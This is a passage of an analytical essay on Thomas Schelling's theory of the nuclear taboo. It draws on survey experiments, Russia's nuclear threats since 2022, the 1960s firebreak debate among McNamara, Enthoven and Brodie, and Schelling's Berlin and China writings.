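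This supports Schelling's claim that people treat "nuclear" as a category of its own, apart from the weapons' effects. But the gap in approval between nuclear and chemical or biological weapons was small (less than 0.15 standard deviations), so much of the aversion may be to weapons of mass destruction in general. The opponents in the study's scenarios had nuclear weapons, while those in the earlier scenarios did not, so fear of retaliation may explain part of the difference from 2013.

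Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, tested the Iran scenario again on 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. They varied how many American troops would die if the ground war continued, though the United States would win it in any case. Support for a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the scenario gave no troop deaths to 50% when it gave 40,000. For a strike killing 2 million, it rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

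They argue that a real taboo would not give way like this. Their data also show that when few American lives were at stake, support was about the same for both strikes, although one killed twenty times as many people. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, the dulling of feeling as the number of victims grows. Another possibility, which would fit Schelling's view, is that many respondents were mainly deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon at all and gave less weight to the number of deaths.

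None of this tests Schelling's theory directly. He was writing about governments that watch each other and expect to deal with each other again, whereas a survey respondent makes one choice and no enemy replies. Even if the public favored a strike, leaders could refuse to order one because they feared the precedent. The public may share that fear. Allison and colleagues report that opposition to nuclear use in the 2013 experiment came mainly from worry that it would set a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States, which is the kind of reasoning Schelling had in mind.

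Public opinion could still affect leaders' expectations. For *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Smetana, Sukin and colleagues ran an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025), participants who heard that the public favored nuclear strikes were more willing to endorse one in response to an Iranian chemical attack, and more likely to think their country would carry it out. Participants also found Indian nuclear threats against Pakistan more credible when the Indian public supported them. This result is probably the most relevant to Schelling because it concerns what officials expect another government to do. On whether to answer a North Korean nuclear strike, public opinion influenced only the British officials.

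### Retaliation, lack of need and luck

Schelling acknowledged that fear of retaliation explains a great deal about the Cold War, but he distinguished the restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union toward each other from their restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation explains less about the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, though the enemy in the first two had nuclear-armed allies.

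Lack of military need is a more serious rival explanation. Guerrillas in jungles and mountains are poor targets, and the JASON study found little to gain from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. This explanation is less convincing for the Pusan perimeter or an invasion fleet off Taiwan. In those cases luck helped the temptation pass, because the Inchon landing worked and China did not invade. Nor did Iraq use its chemical weapons against American troops in 1991. Schelling was confident that if Iraq had done so with devastating effect and the president had decided to escalate beyond conventional weapons, the military would have chosen nuclear ones.

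The record alone can't rule out luck. Schelling's lecture mentions about nine occasions, from Pusan to the Gulf, when someone might have used nuclear weapons against a country that had none. If the chance of use was 10% each time, independently, all nine would pass without it 39% of the time (0.9⁹). If the chance was 30%, that would happen only 4% of the time, which is harder to reconcile with the record. Schelling also believed that the risk fell as the tradition grew, but nine occasions without use can't show a trend. Better evidence for his view is how officials talked, from Dulles complaining about the inhibition to Johnson treating it as something to protect.

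### Russia's threats since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put the tradition under new strain. Within days, President Vladimir Putin ordered Russian nuclear forces onto heightened alert, and other threats followed. That autumn, Russian troops retreated from much of the Kharkiv region and from the city of Kherson. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. As of June 2026, Russia had not used a nuclear weapon, and no country had used one in war since the bombing of Nagasaki almost 81 years earlier.

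The Russian retreats make this a better test of Schelling's account than most, although they did not threaten the survival of the Russian state. Russia's restraint fits his account, but Russia may also have held back because a few nuclear strikes would have gained little on a long front while risking a Western response and the loss of Chinese and Indian goodwill.

Russia's nuclear threats could either strengthen or weaken the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. They frighten people because people see nuclear weapons as different from other weapons, so in a sense the threats depend on the line. But Schelling warned the American government that advertising its readiness to use nuclear weapons would erode the attitude that had developed over decades of non-use, and the same reasoning applies to Russia.

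There is little sign so far that Russia's threats have changed Russian opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of Russians, whose support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable despite the war and the rhetoric around it. Evidence from elsewhere was still limited in June 2026, when *Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2026) presented a project that repeated pre-invasion experiments with 13,200 people to test whether the norm had eroded. Such studies may show whether the public has become more tolerant of nuclear use, but not whether other governments with nuclear weapons now expect threats like Russia's to work, which would matter more to the kind of tradition Schelling described.

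## The 1960s case for stronger conventional forces

A tradition of not using nuclear weapons is little comfort to a government that is about to lose a conventional war. In the early 1960s, officials in the Kennedy administration feared that NATO might face such a loss in Europe. They wanted to build up NATO's conventional forces so that it could respect the line between conventional and nuclear weapons without being defeated.

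They called that line a "firebreak", after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. Brodie (1965) wrote in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that Alain Enthoven, an economist who had moved from RAND to the Pentagon, was the first person he knew to have used the word this way. Enthoven promoted the idea in several public speeches, and the one he gave at Loyola University in Los Angeles on February 10, 1963, attracted particular attention. The idea was older than the word. Brodie had written in 1959 of a "vast watershed of difference" between using and not using nuclear weapons, and Schelling's appendix appeared the next year. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling wrote of "the firebreak, as it was called", and did not claim to have coined the term.

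The officials' case and Schelling's theory favor the same line, so they are easy to confuse, but they address different questions. Schelling explained why two enemies might settle on "none" as a limit. Enthoven and his superior, McNamara, wanted to know how many troops and how much ammunition NATO would need to keep to it. Someone could accept Schelling's theory and still think that NATO had enough divisions, or reject it and want more because they would allow time to negotiate.

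### Why the line needed troops behind it

The officials reasoned that if NATO could not stop a conventional attack, it would soon have to choose between accepting defeat and using nuclear weapons first. In a televised address on the Berlin crisis in July 1961, Kennedy said that the United States intended to have "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action".

The threat to start a nuclear war over a small piece of territory was also becoming harder to believe. In December 1963, McNamara gave NATO ministers a top secret briefing, which Coleman reproduces in *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*. He told them that even after the most effective Soviet surprise attack, the United States could kill more than 100 million people in the Soviet Union and destroy over half its industry. But whatever NATO did to limit the damage, the Soviet Union could still kill tens of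 millions of Americans and somewhat more Western Europeans.

McNamara doubted that tactical nuclear weapons could remove the need for stronger conventional forces. Nobody could predict how the enemy would respond to their use, and it was unclear whether Soviet forces had weapons of suitable yield and range for a restrained reply. An army fighting with tactical nuclear weapons would also need substantial conventional forces. He therefore called these weapons complements to conventional ones, not substitutes.

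He proposed a fairly modest standard. NATO should be able to frustrate Soviet aims in a limited attack unless Soviet leaders chose to use nuclear weapons or to escalate so far that nuclear war became highly probable. This would leave the Soviet Union to decide whether to cross the line. More troops would make NATO less likely to face the kind of local defeat that tempts a government to risk unlimited war, though they would not make such a war any less terrible.

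This reasoning was part of flexible response, the strategy of being able to answer an attack at several levels, with or without nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, Paul Nitze's staff at the Pentagon pressed for it in 1961, and White House officials wanted to raise the threshold for nuclear use even further.

### McNamara's campaign and the missing Soviet soldiers

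In the summer of 1962, McNamara argued publicly at Ann Arbor that better non-nuclear forces were within the alliance's means and could strengthen deterrence (McNamara, 1962, *"No Cities" Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara*). That December, he and Secretary of State Dean Rusk pressed for a conventional buildup at the NATO meeting in Paris, according to the U.S. State Department's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to Certain Missions*.

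*Conventional Arms* (1962), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gives figures that conference sources attributed to McNamara. NATO had 24 divisions in the central European sector. He considered the planned 30 divisions a minimum and thought the alliance would need about 60 within 30 days of a massed Communist attack. He reportedly said that only the 400,000 American troops in Europe and a Canadian brigade were ready for combat.

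Many people thought building stronger conventional forces was hopeless because the Soviet Union supposedly had 175 divisions. In an interview with WGBH, Enthoven recalled how his analysts came to doubt that number. The Soviet army had about two million soldiers, while the American army had about one million but only 16 divisions. If these figures were right, the Soviet Union needed about 11,400 soldiers for each division and the United States needed 62,500.

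Part of the explanation was that the two armies were counting different things. The US Army said it needed 30,000 people in peacetime and 45,000 in wartime to maintain one division in Europe, along with its supporting artillery, engineers and other units. Enthoven's analysts found that Soviet divisions were less than half as large. McNamara added that the familiar total of 175 divisions counted full-strength divisions together with those that had only a small core of personnel. When the analysts counted people, guns and tanks instead, they found that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe.

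That did not mean the two sides would have been equal in a war. An attacker can choose where to concentrate, so equal totals would not guarantee an equal fight at the point of attack. Enthoven also thought NATO had organized and deployed its forces badly for a conventional defense. Many of them lacked supplies. He remembered the British defense secretary, Denis Healey, telling him that the British army in Germany needed only three days' ammunition because the war would be over in three days. Enthoven replied that a three-day supply would ensure that it was. He wanted at least three months' worth.

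Enthoven's office wanted to show that conventional defense was feasible, so it was not neutral. But its arithmetic was sound, and it weakened the claim that Soviet numbers made the effort pointless. McNamara complained in 1963 that some journalists who had dismissed better conventional forces because NATO was hopelessly inferior were now dismissing them because NATO was already equal.

### What the Europeans feared

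The European allies had another objection that better statistics could not answer. Many thought the best way to prevent a war in Europe was to make the Soviet Union expect an American nuclear attack if it started one. In their view, preparing to fight without nuclear weapons might suggest that the United States would hold back the only threat that mattered. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, feared that flexible response would lead to the abandonment of Western Europe. Hoag (1963), in *Implications for NATO of U.S. Controlled Nuclear Response*, observed that even the American preference for centrally controlled nuclear forces based in the United States could look to Europeans like a nuclear withdrawal.

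A successful conventional defense did not appeal to the allies either. Brodie wrote that most Europeans believed a third world war would mean the death of Europe whatever weapons the armies used. American officials tried to reassure them by pointing to the growing number of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, which rose by almost 60% between early 1961 and the end of 1963. The French prime minister, Georges Pompidou, replied that using these weapons would turn Europe into a scorched battleground and leave the United States untouched. The allies therefore disliked both of the American options for limited war, conventional and nuclear, because either war would be fought on their territory.

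Brodie judged in 1965 that the American attempt to persuade the European allies had "quite simply failed". NATO adopted flexible response in 1967, but the allies never built the forces McNamara had wanted, and the agreed strategy stayed vague about when NATO would turn to nuclear weapons. Americans could therefore read it as a plan for a long conventional defense, while Europeans could read it as a promise that NATO would soon resort to nuclear weapons.

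### Brodie's case against the firebreak

Brodie accepted much of the firebreak argument. He thought it had always been insensitive to call the atomic bomb "just another weapon", and he agreed that small operations should stay conventional. But he disagreed with people who wanted NATO to be able to fight a large war without nuclear weapons, and who hoped the Soviet Union would come to believe in the firebreak too.

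Brodie thought the advocates of stronger conventional forces paid too much attention to what the enemy could do and too little to what it wanted. For example, they argued that a limit on the size of nuclear weapons would fail because the enemy could mistake or exaggerate the size of an explosion and reply with a bigger one. Brodie noticed that they hardly ever asked whether the enemy would want to do so, though a government that dreads nuclear war has every reason not to look for an excuse to expand one.

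His most powerful argument concerned a massive Soviet attack, the case for which NATO did most of its planning. Because NATO's forces had a great many nuclear weapons, the Soviet government would attack them only if it accepted a serious risk of nuclear war. A government willing to run that risk might well use nuclear weapons itself once NATO's conventional defense began to succeed, so a stronger defense would not keep the war conventional. The buildup might even make things worse by persuading Soviet leaders that NATO was too frightened to use its nuclear weapons at all.

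To show how tactical nuclear weapons could keep a war from growing, Brodie imagined a clash over access to Berlin that neither side had wanted. Both sides send reinforcements, and the Soviet forces, finding themselves stronger, begin to think they could take the city. The United States then uses two or three nuclear weapons. Brodie argued that this need not lead to a larger Soviet strike, because the Soviet leaders had entered the fight believing they could get out of it without serious losses. They would now view the next step with "utter dismay" and would probably go further only if they expected NATO to back down.

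But if each side trusts the firebreak, each can commit larger and larger conventional forces without much fear. Brodie was therefore glad that Soviet military writers seemed to reject the firebreak. He thought the Soviet Union had retreated so quickly over Cuba in 1962 because its leaders believed any shooting between the superpowers was extremely dangerous. He also noted that China had watched the United States fight in Korea for five months without nuclear weapons before deciding to intervene.

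The firebreak's defenders could reply that Brodie's argument addresses a massive attack, when a limited one was more likely. In his 1963 briefing, McNamara cited a NATO assessment that the Soviet Union might seize a limited objective and then quickly call for negotiations. Soviet leaders could try this without being ready for nuclear war if they believed that NATO would not start one over so small a loss. Conventional forces could deny them that gain. Brodie thought that a "Hamburg grab" of this sort was inconceivable under the Soviet doctrine of the time. He also thought that NATO would see any change in doctrine long in advance, but raising and equipping divisions takes years too.

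McNamara conceded that fear of escalation might deter an attacker, but he thought it "scarcely prudent" to count on an enemy to act conservatively, and he warned that having too few options could encourage gamblers. Brodie fairly summarized his opponents' view, which was that Soviet disbelief in the firebreak might help prevent a war but would be much more dangerous if one began.

The crises of the period do not settle the dispute. Cuba fits Brodie's account, but it fits the officials' account equally well, because the United States also had overwhelming conventional superiority in the Caribbean. Berlin is better evidence for Brodie, because the Soviet Union had the local advantage there and still did not press it. But his confidence rested partly on American nuclear superiority, which the Soviet Union had largely erased by the early 1970s. He also admitted that his scenarios covered only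 a small number of weapons used more or less as demonstrations.

### Schelling's memorandum on Berlin

Schelling had considered the use of a few nuclear weapons in a crisis over Berlin four years before Brodie did. West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and NATO could not have defended it with conventional forces alone. In a memorandum of July 5, 1961, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", Schelling advised the Kennedy administration on what nuclear weapons could do there. The historian Francis Gavin (2026) reports in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Kennedy read the memorandum over a weekend later that month and that it made a "deep impression" on him.

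Schelling saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a regional battle. The campaign would either pause or escalate into general war, in which its local gains would hardly matter. He wanted the government to plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Whether the United States used one weapon or a thousand, he thought the explosions would matter because of how they changed Soviet and American views of the risk and what they implied about how the war should continue or end, while destroying the target would be incidental. Brodie, by contrast, thought a government could best demonstrate its resolve by using nuclear weapons with as much military effect as possible.

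Gavin reads the memorandum as recommending that the United States be prepared to make a demonstration strike on Soviet territory, presumably after it had begun to lose a conventional battle, although Schelling did not spell this out. Schelling expected that the Soviet Union might reply with its own selective strikes. Nitze, who had been an assistant secretary of defense during the crisis, explained in a 1983 interview why he thought this was a "mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would answer with twelve. Sooner or later, one side would stop sending messages and strike first on a large scale to gain the advantage.

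This objection is especially awkward for Schelling because his own argument for "none" gave him little reason to expect an obvious place to stop after three weapons or six. Even if each of Nitze's three steps had only a 20% chance of setting off a general war, the whole sequence would have a 49% chance. The same problem applies to Brodie's two or three weapons over Berlin, unless the Soviet Union gives up at once.

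Schelling would have to answer that a nuclear explosion could frighten the Soviet leaders into settling only because neither side could be sure of controlling what came next. If both sides had been confident of stopping at three explosions, those three would have conveyed very little. This answer is consistent, but it implies that making the signal safe would also weaken it.

### Nuclear weapons and China

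Schelling returned to coercive nuclear use in *Arms and Influence*, this time against a country that could barely respond in kind. China had tested its first nuclear device in October 1964, and in 1965 the United States was bombing North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. Schelling considered a similar bombing campaign against China. Nuclear weapons, he wrote in a passage that Gavin quotes, "are sure to be considered", partly because they would be more efficient. He also thought the stakes in an attack on China might equal or outweigh "the rupturing of our antinuclear traditions".

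In another passage, he wrote that it "might indeed take nuclear weapons to shock the Chinese" into seeing that the Americans were serious. He expected that the United States would probably use low-yield nuclear weapons in China to attempt what it was doing in North Vietnam with conventional bombs. Some of this is prediction rather than advice, and he did count the damage to the tradition as a disadvantage. But he was willing to imagine the United States accepting that damage, which is hard to reconcile with his 2005 lecture, in which he called the tradition a treasure.

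Although Schelling advocated a firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons, a 1966 survey of the nuclear debate from the U.S. Naval Institute placed him with the strategist Herman Kahn among the writers who refused to rule out a limited and rationally conducted nuclear war.

Gavin sees a wider conflict in Schelling's work. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin looked for ways to reduce the danger of a war that neither side wanted. In *The Strategy of Conflict* and *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained how a government could exploit that danger to get its way. Gavin traces the conflict to American policy, since the United States wanted a stable relationship with the Soviet Union but also to protect distant allies by threatening to do something very destabilizing.

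Gavin is right about Schelling's advice, but the theory behind it is more consistent than he suggests. Crossing a line sends a strong signal only if both sides regard the line as important. Schelling could therefore defend the nuclear line and recommend crossing it in an emergency without contradicting his theory. But a government cannot do both for long, because each nuclear signal would reduce the shock that gives such signals their meaning. Schelling knew this, and in his Berlin memorandum he listed precedent among the effects of nuclear use. He gave no method for deciding when a crisis was important enough to justify crossing the line.

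The passages on China show the same weakness as Japan's use of gas there. When a country had little ability to respond, the remaining reasons for restraint were concern about the Soviet reaction and about later wars. In 1966 Schelling evidently did not think these would always be enough.

### Was the Soviet buildup arms control?

Schelling later claimed that both blocs had supported the line by investing in conventional forces. Throughout the 1960s, the official Soviet position was that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear. Yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on non-nuclear forces, especially aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, and Schelling argued that these would have been "utterly useless" in a war bound to go nuclear. He concluded that Soviet leaders had tacitly accepted that a war could be conventional and that they had an interest in keeping it so. He called the two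 sides' spending on conventional forces the most important East–West arms understanding of the Cold War, with the possible exception of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

Soviet military thinking gives some support to this. Brodie noticed in 1965 that Soviet writers were becoming slightly more willing to accept that a war could stay non-nuclear. From the late 1960s, Soviet and Warsaw Pact exercises often began with a conventional phase, and in 1982 the Soviet Union publicly pledged not to use nuclear weapons first.

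The evidence from the early 1960s is much less favorable. A Czechoslovak war plan of October 1964, which historians found after the Cold War, assigned more than a hundred nuclear missiles and bombs to an advance through southern Germany into France. In *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, Watts (2013) writes that the United States spent years looking for alternatives to general nuclear war, while the Soviet Union made no comparable effort.

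Schelling's inference from the spending is also too quick. As McNamara told the allies, an army needs substantial conventional forces even in a tactical nuclear war. The Soviet Union also used its divisions to hold Eastern Europe, and sent them into Czechoslovakia in 1968. In his interview with WGBH, Enthoven said Soviet forces were there to intimidate Western Europe into a more compliant foreign policy. They would have been worth the money for that purpose even if nobody expected to fight a conventional war.

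The bombers Schelling singled out are probably the most doubtful part of his case. By the 1970s, Soviet planners intended to use conventional air strikes early in a war to destroy NATO's nuclear weapons before NATO could fire them. This plan gave the Soviet Union a good reason to want a conventional phase, but the strikes would have put NATO under growing pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still had them.
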